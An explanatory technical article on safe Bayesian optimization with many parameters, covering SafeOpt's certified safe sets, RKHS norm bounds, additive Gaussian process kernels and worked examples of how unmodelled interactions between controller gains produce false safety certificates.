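# Safe Bayesian optimization with many parameters: additive kernels, random subspaces and learned subspaces

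## What does safe Bayesian optimization promise, and why do many parameters make it hard?

Safe Bayesian optimization tunes a machine, an industrial process or a medical therapy by testing different settings when a bad setting can do harm. A statistical model of the results so far estimates how safe each untested setting is, and the method tests only settings that are safe with high probability according to the model. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced the approach in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) with an algorithm called SafeOpt, which they tested on movie ratings and on muscle responses recorded from rats with spinal cord injuries. Engineers have since used SafeOpt and related algorithms on drones, legged robots, electric drives and a particle accelerator.

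In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 studies that ran Bayesian optimization, safe or not, directly on hardware, and found that the vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters. Safe Bayesian optimization becomes very slow with more than a few parameters, because each test certifies only a tiny share of the possible settings as safe.

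### Controllers that a bad setting can break

A controller converts sensor readings into motor commands, and its gains set how strongly it reacts to errors in position or speed. Poor gains can make a drone sluggish, or unstable enough to crash. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used SafeOpt to tune two gains of a small commercial quadrotor. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and a score computed over five seconds penalized tracking error and control effort. They laid a grid of 10,000 gain pairs over a range that deliberately included pairs certain to cause a crash, and started from a pair that gave stable but poor flight. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with an unstable controller, at the corner of the range where the model's uncertainty was greatest. In 30 flights with SafeOpt, the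 score never fell below the safety threshold, and the gains it found gave a fast, smooth response.

Electric motors can have more gains to set. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) worked on a permanent magnet synchronous motor in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*. The motor's controller nests two current loops inside a speed loop. Each loop has two gains, and engineers have to choose all six together because the loops affect one another. Bad gains can cause instability or excessive current, and a single trial may take minutes.

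A setting x is a vector of values for all D parameters, where D is 2 for the drone and 6 for the motor. The engineer wants to maximize an unknown objective f(x) while keeping x safe, which means keeping an unknown safety function g(x) at or above 0. The original SafeOpt used the same function for the objective and safety. So did the drone trial, where "unsafe" meant scoring well below the starting gains. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separated the two and allowed several safety functions. One of its examples of g is the smallest distance between a robot and an obstacle during a run.

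### Certifying a setting before testing it

The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of settings follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two settings, that is, how strongly the model assumes them to be related. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

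k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the settings and the length-scale ℓ fixes how far the resemblance extends. Before any test, this model has mean 0 and variance 1 at every setting.

After t tests with noisy results, the posterior mean and variance at a setting x are

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x).

Here yₜ lists the results, Kₜ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of tested settings, kₜ(x) lists the kernel values between x and each tested setting, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance in the model. The mean is a weighted sum of the results. The variance starts at k(x, x), shrinks as tests accumulate near x, and does not depend on the measured values.

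The confidence interval at x runs from lₜ(x) = μₜ(x) − βσₜ(x) to uₜ(x) = μₜ(x) + βσₜ(x), where β is a multiplier the user must choose. The certified safe set consists of all settings whose lower confidence bound for g is at least 0.

With no data, the lower bound is −β everywhere, so the certified safe set is empty. The engineer therefore supplies a safe seed, a setting known to be safe before the search starts, such as sluggish but stable gains from a simulation. Suppose a noise-free test of the seed gives g = 1. A setting whose kernel value with the seed is ρ then has posterior mean ρ and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). With β = 2, the lower bound ρ − 2√(1 − ρ²) is at least zero as long as ρ is at least √0.8, or about 0.894. Every setting that similar to the seed enters the certified safe set without being tested. The seed must also exceed the threshold by some margin. In the drone trial,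 a threshold equal to the starting score would have kept the algorithm from certifying any neighbouring gains.

### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt starts each round by recomputing the confidence intervals from all results so far and updating the certified safe set. The original version also relied on a known Lipschitz constant L, a cap on how much g can change per unit of distance. It certified a new setting x′ if the lower bound at some already certified x, minus L times the distance from x to x′, was at least zero. Sui and colleagues noted that the confidence intervals alone could certify settings. In their 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that the search stays safe without L, although they could no longer show that it explores everything within its reach.

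Next, SafeOpt looks for two kinds of certified settings to test, possible maximizers and expanders. A possible maximizer is one whose upper bound for f is at least as high as the best lower bound for f in the certified safe set; any other certified setting cannot be the best. An expander is one whose test could enlarge the set, because a result at the upper end of the interval for g would certify at least one new setting. SafeOpt tests the setting with the widest confidence interval across both groups, adds the result to the data and begins the next round. Once the widest interval is below a chosen tolerance, the search can stop and return the certified setting with the highest lower bound for f.

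Under this rule, the drone's first flights tested gains close to the seed until the model had enough data to certify a region around it. The next flights tested widely spaced gains and expanded the region, and the last ones tested gains clustered around the best.

Testing expanders does not directly improve f, but it can open the way to better settings. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a greedier variant that always tests the certified setting with the highest upper bound for f. On 100 random functions of two parameters, the greedier variant found worse settings on average. It sometimes ignored low-scoring settings at the edge of the certified region and so never reached the better settings beyond it.

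### What the guarantee states

SafeOpt's safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting x the algorithm tests satisfies g(x) ≥ 0. The engineer chooses δ before the run. With δ = 0.01, the chance of even one unsafe test is at most 1%, however long the run lasts.

The probability refers only to measurement noise. The function g is fixed, and Berkenkamp and colleagues remark in the 2016 paper that even an adversary could have picked it, provided it meets the theorem's conditions. The guarantee applies to the noise-free value g(x), so a single measurement at a safe setting can still be below zero.

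The theorem also shows that, after enough tests, the recommended setting comes within a chosen tolerance of the best one that a search can safely reach from the seed. The best reachable setting may not be the best safe setting overall, because the search cannot certify better settings that lie beyond a band of unsafe ones.

The safety proof is short. If g lies inside its confidence interval at every setting and in every round, then any certified x has g(x) ≥ lₜ(x) ≥ 0. The difficulty is choosing β large enough for the intervals to hold throughout. The theory gives such a β if the kernel fits g, the engineer knows bounds on the complexity of g and on the noise, and the seed is safe.

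The kernel fits if g belongs to its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. This space contains all functions of the form g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), which are weighted sums of kernel bumps centred on points xᵢ, together with the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm measures complexity relative to the kernel; for a finite sum it is

‖g‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ).

Functions that change more steeply have larger norms. With a squared-exponential kernel of length-scale 0.5, a function that drops from 1 to −1 over a distance of 1 has a norm of at least 1.5. If it drops that far over a distance of 0.24, its norm is at least 4.3. A bound B on the norm therefore rules out very steep drops between tested settings. If such drops were possible, no finite number of tests could certify an untested setting.

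The noise condition requires measurement errors with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation R. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review several valid choices of β. One that a computer can evaluate directly from the data is, for λ at most 1,

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The determinant grows as the tests add information. Without noise, the second term vanishes and β equals B. With noise, λ = R² and δ = 0.01, the second term is at least 3, so β must exceed B + 3. The formula in the original SafeOpt paper gives a much larger multiplier, above 300 by the tenth test with δ = 0.01, even under favourable assumptions about the kernel. With confidence intervals that wide, a search would hardly expand beyond its initial safe seed.

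Stenger and colleagues found that practitioners mostly set β to 2 or 3 instead. The drone trial used 2. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the theorem's guarantee no longer applies when β is set by such a rule of thumb. The 30 clean flights are thus evidence that the method can work in practice, but the guarantee did not cover them.

The bound B is the most difficult of the four conditions, because engineers seldom know enough to derive it. According to *PACSBO* (2024), a paper on estimating the norm from data, a bound that is too high can make the search overly conservative, and one that is too low can make it unsafe. The kernel can also be chosen wrongly. A function in the RKHS of one squared-exponential kernel can fall outside that of another that differs only in its length-scale.

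### The cost of dimension

SafeOpt searches a finite list of settings, as do most current safe methods, according to Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*. For continuous parameters, this list is a grid. With 20 values per parameter, the grid has 20² = 400 settings for two parameters and 20⁶ = 64 million for six. At the drone trial's resolution of 100 values per gain, a grid for the motor's six gains would have a trillion settings.

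Computing 64 million confidence intervals per round is slow but feasible. The search for expanders takes much more computation, because in its plain form it compares every certified setting with every uncertified one, which is about 10¹⁵ pairs if half the grid is certified. The number of tests after which the theorem guarantees a near-optimal setting also grows at least in proportion to the number of reachable grid points. For a fine grid in six dimensions, that is far more tests than anyone could run on hardware.

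Better algorithms reduce this burden. In the drone trial, Berkenkamp and colleagues checked candidates in order of decreasing uncertainty and stopped at the first expander. Bottero and colleagues choose tests in the continuous space, without a grid.

No such improvement helps with how little a single test reveals. Scale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible settings fill a unit cube, and place the seed at its centre. Take the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 0.5, prior mean 0 and prior variance 1, a noise-free seed value of 1, and β = 2, which here amounts to a norm bound of B = 2. The seed certifies all settings with a kernel value of at least 0.894, as calculated above. Solving exp(−r²/0.5) = 0.894 for the distance r gives about 0.24. The certified safe set is a ball of that radius, whatever the number of parameters, but its share of the cube collapses:

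| Parameters D | Grid settings at 20 values each | Share of the cube certified by the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 64 million | 0.09% |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 0.00014%, or about one millionth |

Small changes in many parameters add up to a large distance. If an engineer moves two parameters by 0.1 each, a tenth of their range, the new setting lies 0.14 from the seed and the certificate covers it. Moving ten parameters by 0.1 each puts the setting 0.32 from the seed, outside the certified ball.

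If every later test certified a ball of the same size, filling the cube would take at least 1,100 tests for six parameters and more than 700,000 for ten. These figures are rough, because neighbouring tests pool their information, tests at settings with a larger g certify larger regions, and a search needs only a path to a good setting. The radius also grows in proportion to the length-scale, so a smoother function is easier to explore. Still, the figures far exceed the 30 flights of the drone trial. Wang and colleagues have seen the same problem with controllers, where kernels that treat all parameters as one joint interaction often learn slowly from the few hardware trials that engineers can run.

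Certifying more settings from each test requires a stronger assumption about g than smoothness, and finding good settings in few tests requires some structure that the search can exploit. Additive kernels encode the assumption that a function is a sum of parts, each depending on only a few parameters, so what a test reveals about one part carries over to settings where the other parameters differ. Random-subspace methods confine the tests to randomly drawn lines or low-dimensional slices, which should contain good settings if the objective varies along few enough directions. Learned-subspace methods use data to estimate the few directions along which the functions vary, then model the functions as constant along all the others.

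## How does an additive kernel let a few tests certify many untested settings?

*Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) illustrates the assumption behind additive kernels with the price of a car, which is roughly the sum of the prices of its features, such as a sunroof. A model that has learned what each feature adds can predict the price of combinations that were not in its data. If a safety function g has the same structure, then in the simplest case the model's uncertainty about g can fall to zero at settings that nobody has tested.

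### Building the kernel

The construction starts with a one-dimensional base kernel for each parameter, for instance a squared-exponential kernel with its own length-scale. Write zᵢ = kᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) for the value of the i-th base kernel at the settings x and x′. Duvenaud and colleagues combine these values into one sum per order:

e₁ = z₁ + z₂ + … + z_D

e₂ = z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + … (all pairs of different parameters)

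e_q = the sum of the products zᵢ₁zᵢ₂…zᵢ_q over all sets of q different parameters.

The full kernel is a weighted sum over the orders,

k(x, x′) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_D e_D,

with weights of zero or more. Adding two kernels corresponds to adding two independent random functions. With e₁ alone, the model therefore contains only functions of the form g₁(x₁) + … + g_D(x_D), and e₂ adds parts that depend on two parameters jointly. An additive kernel of order q sets all weights above w_q to zero. The last sum, e_D, is a single product of all base kernels. If these are squared-exponential, e_D is the ordinary squared-exponential kernel in D dimensions, which treats all parameters as one joint interaction.

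A product of base kernels is large only if two settings are similar in every parameter it includes, whereas a sum stays large as long as they are similar in most of them. For example, with ten parameters scaled from 0 to 1 and a length-scale of 0.5, the ordinary kernel gives a value of 0.14 for two settings that differ in one parameter by its whole range. The first-order kernel with w₁ = 1/10 gives 0.91, because the other nine parameters are equal.

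Computing the kernel looks expensive, since 20 parameters have about a million subsets. Duvenaud and colleagues avoid listing them by using the Newton–Girard formulas, which build each order sum from the lower ones and from the power sums s_m = z₁ᵐ + … + z_Dᵐ:

e_q = (1/q) · (e_{q−1}s₁ − e_{q−2}s₂ + e_{q−3}s₃ − …), with e₀ = 1.

For q = 2, this is the rule that the square of a sum equals the sum of the squares plus twice the sum of the pairwise products. With z = (0.9, 0.8, 0.5), s₁ is 2.2 and s₂ is 1.7, so e₂ = (2.2² − 1.7)/2 = 1.57, which matches adding the pairwise products directly (0.72 + 0.45 + 0.40). Computing all orders takes steps proportional to D² instead of 2^D.

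The weights can come from prior knowledge or from data. Duvenaud and colleagues chose the weights that made the observed data most probable. On a data set about concrete, the first order received 71% of the total weight, and the additive model's mean squared prediction error was 0.089, against 0.157 for the ordinary kernel. On simulated data from a robot arm with eight inputs, 99.5% of the weight went to the eighth order, so the fit revealed no low-order structure to use. Such weights are hard to interpret because a two-parameter part can also absorb effects that belong to one parameter. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) removes this ambiguity by requiring the parts to be orthogonal. With that constraint, the high-order terms could be dropped on every data set in the paper.

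### The norm of a sum

The safety guarantee needs a bound B on the RKHS norm of g, so it matters how the norm behaves when kernels are added. The answer goes back to Aronszajn (1950), in *Theory of reproducing kernels*. If k = k₁ + … + k_M, the RKHS of k contains exactly the functions that split into parts g₁ + … + g_M, with each part in the RKHS of its own kernel, and

‖g‖² = min ( ‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_M‖² ),

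where the minimum runs over all possible splits. The norm is thus the cost of the cheapest way to divide the function among the parts. If the kernels have weights w_j, each term becomes ‖g_j‖²/w_j, as *Adaptive Learning in Cartesian Product of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) spells out, so a part with a small weight is expensive to use.

The minimum is needed because the same function can often be split in several ways. Suppose two parts can each contain a constant, and a constant c adds c² to the sum being minimized. Putting the constant 2 entirely into one part adds 4, while putting 1 into each adds only 2. *Let Time Tell* (2026), a paper on time series, points out that any split gives an upper bound on the norm. An engineer who can bound the effect of each gain separately therefore has a valid B without finding the split that minimizes the sum.

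Such a bound grows with the number of parts. For example, with ten parameters, the first-order kernel with w₁ = 1/10, and parts with a norm of 0.5 each, the split gives ‖g‖² ≤ 10 × (10 × 0.25) = 25, so B = 5. Before any test, the interval for g runs from −5 to 5, which is the range that ten effects of up to 0.5 each, in either direction, can add up to. The advantage of an additive kernel is that tests shrink the intervals quickly, even though they start wide.

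### Disjoint and overlapping groups

The first additive models in this line of work used only one-parameter components. In *Additive Covariance Kernels for High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Modeling*, Durrande, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2011) generated random functions that were half additive and half joint, and used ten tests per parameter. As the number of parameters grew, a model with a joint kernel soon explained almost none of the variation, while one with a first-order kernel still recovered the additive trend.

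Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos (2015), in *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models*, brought additive kernels to Bayesian optimization, without safety constraints. They divide the parameters into disjoint groups of limited size and assume that parameters interact only within their group. Choosing the next test also takes little computation, because their algorithm scores a setting by an upper bound that is a sum over groups, so it can optimize each group separately and join the results. When the groups are unknown, it tries a few random divisions and keeps the one that fits the data best. In one experiment, the algorithm tuned the 22 thresholds of a face detector. Four groups of up to six thresholds worked best, and the search found thresholds that beat the software's defaults.

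Disjoint groups cannot represent a chain of interactions. In the motor controller, suppose the gains of the speed loop interact with those of each current loop, but the two current loops do not interact with each other. Disjoint groups would have to put all six gains together, which leaves no additive structure. Rolland, Scarlett and colleagues (2018), in *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Additive Models with Overlapping Groups*, allow a parameter to belong to several groups, so the motor could have two overlapping groups of four gains. They connect any two parameters that share a group with an edge in a graph, and find the next test by passing partial results through this graph. Computing time grows exponentially with the size of the largest set of parameters that are all connected to each other, after the algorithm has added any edges it needs.

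For squared-exponential parts of at most q parameters, both papers bound the information that T tests can yield by a multiple of D·q^q·(log T)^(q+1). This information is a standard measure of how much there is to learn, and its bound grows with the order q and the number of parts instead of exponentially with D. The safety multiplier β depends on the same information through its determinant term, so a lower-order kernel also permits narrower intervals when measurements are noisy.

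Rolland and colleagues can also learn the graph from data, but in their simulations the learned graph was poor at the start, when there were few results to learn from. A poor graph wastes some tests in an ordinary search, but it is more serious in a safe search, which relies on the kernel for its certificates from the first test onwards. The choice of order also carries more risk in a safe search. Kandasamy and colleagues found that groups smaller than the true ones often did better, since a simple model needs less data, and *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Tree-Structured Additive Models* (2020) likewise argues for simpler decompositions because tests are scarce. Both arguments concern the objective f, where a wrong model leads to a worse result but not to an accident.

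### Three tests fix a fourth corner

Suppose that g is a first-order sum of two parameters, g(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), and write 0 for a parameter's value at the seed and 1 for some new value. Then

g(1,1) = g₁(1) + g₂(1)

= [g₁(1) + g₂(0)] + [g₁(0) + g₂(1)] − [g₁(0) + g₂(0)]

= g(1,0) + g(0,1) − g(0,0).

Tests at three corners of a rectangle determine the value at the fourth. They don't determine g₁ and g₂ separately, because adding a constant to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged. This holds for a rectangle of any size, whatever the length-scale.

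A Gaussian process with a first-order kernel reproduces this identity exactly. Write k(·, x) for the kernel bump centred on x. Since the kernel is a sum over parameters, its bumps satisfy the same equation as g:

k(·, (1,1)) = k(·, (1,0)) + k(·, (0,1)) − k(·, (0,0)).

In *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) describe the noise-free posterior variance at x as the squared distance from the bump k(·, x) to the nearest weighted sum of the bumps at the tested settings. The bump at the fourth corner is itself such a weighted sum, so the distance and the variance are both zero there. Durrande and colleagues reached the same result by direct calculation. In *An analytic comparison of regularization methods for Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Le Riche and colleagues (2016) note that if the kernel is additive, any corner of a rectangle is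 redundant once the other three are in the data.

Zero variance has a consequence for safety that is easy to overlook. Kanagawa and colleagues also show that the posterior standard deviation is the worst-case error for functions of norm 1. Without noise, every function g in the RKHS therefore satisfies

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖g‖ · σ(x).

Where σ(x) is zero, the right-hand side is zero for every norm. Doubling B as a precaution therefore widens most intervals at untested settings but leaves the one at the fourth corner at zero width. The certificate for that corner depends entirely on the assumption that g is additive.

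### A worked example

Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes in two gains from their values at the seed, and let the kernel be k = ½k₁ + ½k₂, where the base kernels k₁ and k₂ are squared-exponential with length-scale 0.5. As in the earlier example, the seed has g(0,0) = 1, tests are noise-free, and β = B = 2. Suppose g is additive and has norm at most 2. The engineer wants to know whether it is safe to raise both gains by 0.3.

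The base kernel's value over a distance of 0.3 is exp(−0.18), or about 0.835. A setting with only one gain raised has a kernel value of (0.835 + 1)/2 = 0.918 with the seed, which gives a lower bound of

0.918 − 2√(1 − 0.918²) = 0.12.

The seed therefore certifies each change on its own. Making both changes together gives a kernel value of 0.835 and a lower bound of −0.26, so the search cannot test that setting yet.

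The engineer tests the single changes and finds g(0.3, 0) = 0.7 and g(0, 0.3) = 0.8. The model's prediction for the double change becomes 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0. Its lower bound rises from −0.26 to 0.5, so the double change enters the certified safe set without a test. The certification is correct because g is additive, which makes its true value there 0.5 as well.

With an ordinary two-dimensional squared-exponential kernel, the same three results are not enough to certify the double change. The predicted value is 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so with β = 2 the lower bound is −0.05, which is just too low.

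The additive model can also rule settings out. If each single change had lowered g to 0.45, both would still have been safe, but the prediction for the double change would have been 0.45 + 0.45 − 1 = −0.1, which is unsafe. Two changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together even if they don't interact, because their effects add up.

The result depends on computing the uncertainty of the whole sum at once. To optimize each group separately, the algorithm of Kandasamy and colleagues replaces σ(x) with the sum of the parts' standard deviations. Rolland and colleagues prove that this sum is never smaller than σ(x) and can be larger by any factor. They trace an error in the earlier paper's proof of its performance guarantee to this difference. In the example, each part has a standard deviation of 0.48 at the fourth corner, because the three tests don't determine how a constant is split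 between the parts. The parts' errors cancel exactly, so the true standard deviation of the sum is 0, but adding the two deviations gives 0.96. A safety interval based on 0.96 would run from about −1.4 to 2.4, which is too wide to certify any new setting.

### More parameters and higher orders

The identity extends to any number of parameters. For a first-order sum, the effect of changing several parameters is the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. If S is the set of changed parameters, x_S the setting with those changes, and xᵢ here the setting with only parameter i changed, then

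g(x_S) = g(seed) + Σ_{i in S} [ g(xᵢ) − g(seed) ].

D + 1 tests, one at the seed and one for each parameter, determine g at all 2^D corners of a box. For the motor's six gains, seven tests would determine g at 64 settings.

Testing more values per parameter determines g at many more settings. If each of D parameters has 20 values, a search that starts at the seed and varies one parameter at a time needs 1 + 19D tests to cover every value. For six parameters, 115 tests would determine g on the whole grid of 64 million settings, and for ten parameters, 191 tests would determine it on 10 trillion. A safe search could rarely test all those values, because some would be unsafe and it would have to move outwards along each axis in certified steps. But its tests would still determine g at every combination of the values it did reach.

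Duvenaud and colleagues demonstrated this kind of long-range inference on a sum of two sine waves, one along each axis. All the training data came from a small L-shaped region. The additive model recovered both waves and correctly predicted a peak far from any training point, at a pair of values that appeared only separately in the data.

Noise weakens the effect, especially at distant corners. At the fourth corner of a rectangle, the estimate g(1,0) + g(0,1) − g(0,0) contains three measurement errors, so its variance is three times that of a single measurement. The model's posterior variance is no larger than this, because the model weights the data at least as well as the formula does. If all D parameters change, the formula subtracts the seed's value D − 1 times, and the upper limit becomes D + (D − 1)² times the variance of one measurement. For ten parameters, the limit is 91 times that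 variance, or 9.5 times the standard deviation. Most of this variance comes from the seed, the one setting the engineer can repeat without any doubt about safety. Testing the seed nine times instead of once reduces the limit on the standard deviation from 9.5 to 4.4 times that of one measurement.

If parameters interact in pairs, three corners no longer determine the fourth, but a similar rule holds one dimension higher. For a sum of parts with at most two parameters each,

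g(1,1,1) = g(1,1,0) + g(1,0,1) + g(0,1,1) − g(1,0,0) − g(0,1,0) − g(0,0,1) + g(0,0,0).

In general, the values of an additive function of order q at the corners of a (q+1)-dimensional cube sum to zero if the values at neighbouring corners are added with opposite signs. Each part of the function depends on at most q of the q + 1 parameters, so at least one parameter does not affect it. The part has the same value at two corners that differ only in that parameter, and since those values are added with opposite signs, they cancel. The value at the last corner can therefore be calculated from the values at all the others.

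Repeating this step shows how many tests fix a whole box. It is enough to test every corner at which at most q parameters differ from the seed:

| Parameters D | Corners of the box | Tests needed, order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 | 22 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 56 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 211 | 1,351 |

For six gains, allowing pairwise interactions triples the number of tests, and allowing three-way interactions still requires testing two-thirds of the corners. Additivity saves the most tests when D is large and the interaction order is low.

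An engineer who is unsure about interactions can give the higher orders a small weight instead of zero. Wang and colleagues use a weighted sum of orders for both the objective and the safety functions of their controllers. In the worked example, adding a pair term of weight w₂ to the kernel raises the standard deviation at the fourth corner from zero to at most 2(1 − 0.835)√w₂, which is about 0.10 for w₂ = 0.1. The interval there then has some width, which grows with B. Setting w₂ = 0 excludes any interaction between the two gains, so the certificate can be false if the real machine has one.

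## What happens to the certificate when parameters interact in ways the kernel leaves out?

A false certificate can come from one strong interaction that the kernel leaves out, or from many weak ones.

### One missing interaction

Let x₁ and x₂ again be the changes in two gains from their values at the seed, now scaled so that 1 is the largest change allowed. Suppose the true safety function is

g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 0.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ − x₁x₂.

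The last term is the interaction, which is zero when only one gain has changed, so tests along the axes cannot detect it. A search along each axis finds g(0,0) = 1, g(1,0) = 0.8 and g(0,1) = 0.8. From these three points, a first-order model predicts 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 at (1,1), with a standard deviation of 0 if there is no noise. The lower bound is therefore 0.6 for every β, and (1,1) enters the certified safe set even though its true value is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.4.

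If the engineer raises both gains by the same amount t, the true value is 1 − 0.4t − t², which stays positive until t reaches about 0.82, so smaller joint changes are safe. The model predicts 1 − 0.4t, which never drops below 0.6 for t up to 1. Equal changes between about 0.82 and 1 are therefore certified but unsafe.

A much better additive approximation, 1.25 − 0.7x₁ − 0.7x₂, stays within 0.25 of g over the whole square, and no additive function has a smaller worst-case gap. This gap is the misspecification error ε. The prediction at (1,1) is off by 1.0, or four times ε, because the gaps at all four corners add up. An engineer who knew ε could widen the intervals to allow for it, but ε can't be estimated from the three tests because an additive function fits them perfectly.

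### Many small interactions

Interactions can also be too small to matter in pairs and still add up to an unsafe setting. Take ten parameters and

g(x) = 1 − 0.05 · (sum of all xᵢ) − 0.02 · (sum of xᵢxⱼ over all 45 pairs).

The engineer tests the seed and each of the ten single changes, which gives 1 and ten values of 0.95. For any two changes together, the first-order model predicts 0.90 and the truth is 0.88. An error of 0.02 looks negligible, but the number of interacting pairs grows much faster than the number of changed parameters:

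| Parameters changed from 0 to 1 | Interacting pairs | Predicted g | True g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

Without noise, the eleven tests certify all 1,024 corners of the box as safe. The ten corners where nine parameters are changed and the one where all ten are changed are unsafe.

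Both false certificates come from changing one parameter at a time and trusting the model to predict their combined effects. Kandasamy and colleagues considered a similar plan for ordinary optimization, which would optimize one group of parameters while holding the others constant. They rejected it partly because it would test only a few low-dimensional slices of the space and so rely too heavily on additivity.

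### Why more data can make the intervals worse

With a fixed kernel, the intervals can't widen when a result contradicts the model, because the posterior variance doesn't depend on the measured values. A surprising result moves only the mean, and every additional test lowers the variance or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose that in the two-gain example the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the kernel is ½k₁ + ½k₂ with length-scale 0.5, and the measurements equal the true values. After tests at three corners, the model predicts 0.60 at (1,1) with a standard deviation of 0.086. The engineer then tests (1,1) and measures −0.4, which is ten standard deviations below the prediction, even when the standard deviation includes the noise in the new measurement. The update moves the mean to −0.15 and halves the model's standard deviation to 0.043. With β = 2, the new interval runs from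 −0.24 to −0.06, which excludes the value just measured.

The model's predictions at the other corners also get worse. It now predicts 1.25 at the seed, where g is 1, and 0.55 at each single change, where g is 0.8. The true values lie outside all four intervals, even though the engineer has tested all four settings. The model has no interaction term, so it spreads the discrepancy over the corners and treats what remains as measurement noise. Repeating each test 100 times would shrink the standard deviation to 0.004 but would not correct the predictions.

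Raising the norm bound B does not solve the problem either, because the RKHS of a first-order kernel contains no functions with interactions. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) consider it harmless in most cases to assume that the function belongs to the RKHS. That is reasonable for the ordinary squared-exponential kernel, whose functions can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded region, but it is a strong assumption for additive kernels.

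### Safety limits that depend on the worst moment

Engineers often define safety by a worst case, such as the highest current during a run or the smallest of several margins. Such a measure need not be additive, even if each of the currents or margins is additive.

For example, suppose a motor's current must stay below 10 amperes and peaks twice in each run. The first peak is 9 amperes whatever the gains. The second is 8 + 1.2x₁ + 1.2x₂ amperes, a plain sum with no interaction. The safety function is 10 minus the higher of the two peaks:

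| Setting | First peak | Second peak | Safety margin g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 9 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| (1,0) | 9 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| (0,1) | 9 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| (1,1) | 9 | 10.4 | −0.4 |

These four values are the same as in the first example, so a first-order model of g again certifies (1,1) with a predicted margin of 0.6. At the seed, the first peak masks the second peak's remaining margin.

In this case, the engineer can avoid the error by modelling each peak as a separate safety function. The second peak's margins at the first three corners are 2, 0.8 and 0.8, so the additive model predicts 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 = −0.4 at the fourth, which is correct. This remedy works only if the engineer can measure the component quantities separately and each one is additive.

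### Can safe tests reveal the interaction?

Additivity is testable near the seed. The engineer picks a small step h, tests all four corners of a square and computes the contrast

g(h,h) − g(h,0) − g(0,h) + g(0,0).

The contrast is zero if the two parameters don't interact. If g contains the term −c·x₁x₂, where c is the strength of the interaction, the contrast is −ch². In the first example c = 1, so a step of h = 0.1 gives a contrast of only −0.01, although the same interaction lowers g by 1 at the far corner.

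Noise easily hides so small an effect. If a single measurement has standard deviation R and the engineer repeats each corner n times, the contrast has a standard deviation of 2R/√n. For the true contrast to be at least two standard deviations from zero, n must satisfy

n ≥ 16R² / (c²h⁴).

With R = 0.05, c = 1 and h = 0.1, this gives 400 repeats at each of the four corners, or 1,600 tests for one pair. The estimate would still fall short of two standard deviations about half the time. Ten parameters have 45 pairs, but these can share the tests at the seed and at the single-parameter changes, so testing them all takes 56 settings and 22,400 tests. If no pair interacted, about two pairs would exceed the two-standard-deviation threshold by chance. *Categorical Optimization with Bayesian Anchored Latent Trust Regions for Structural Design* (2026) also warns that sparse, noisy observations may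 not reveal the true pattern of interactions.

Larger steps help a great deal, because the required number of repeats falls with the fourth power of h:

| Step h | Size of the contrast | Repeats at each corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Whether a larger step is safe depends on the interaction the engineer is trying to measure. The setting (0.5, 0.5) is safe with c = 1, where g = 0.55, but would be unsafe with c = 4, where g = −0.2.

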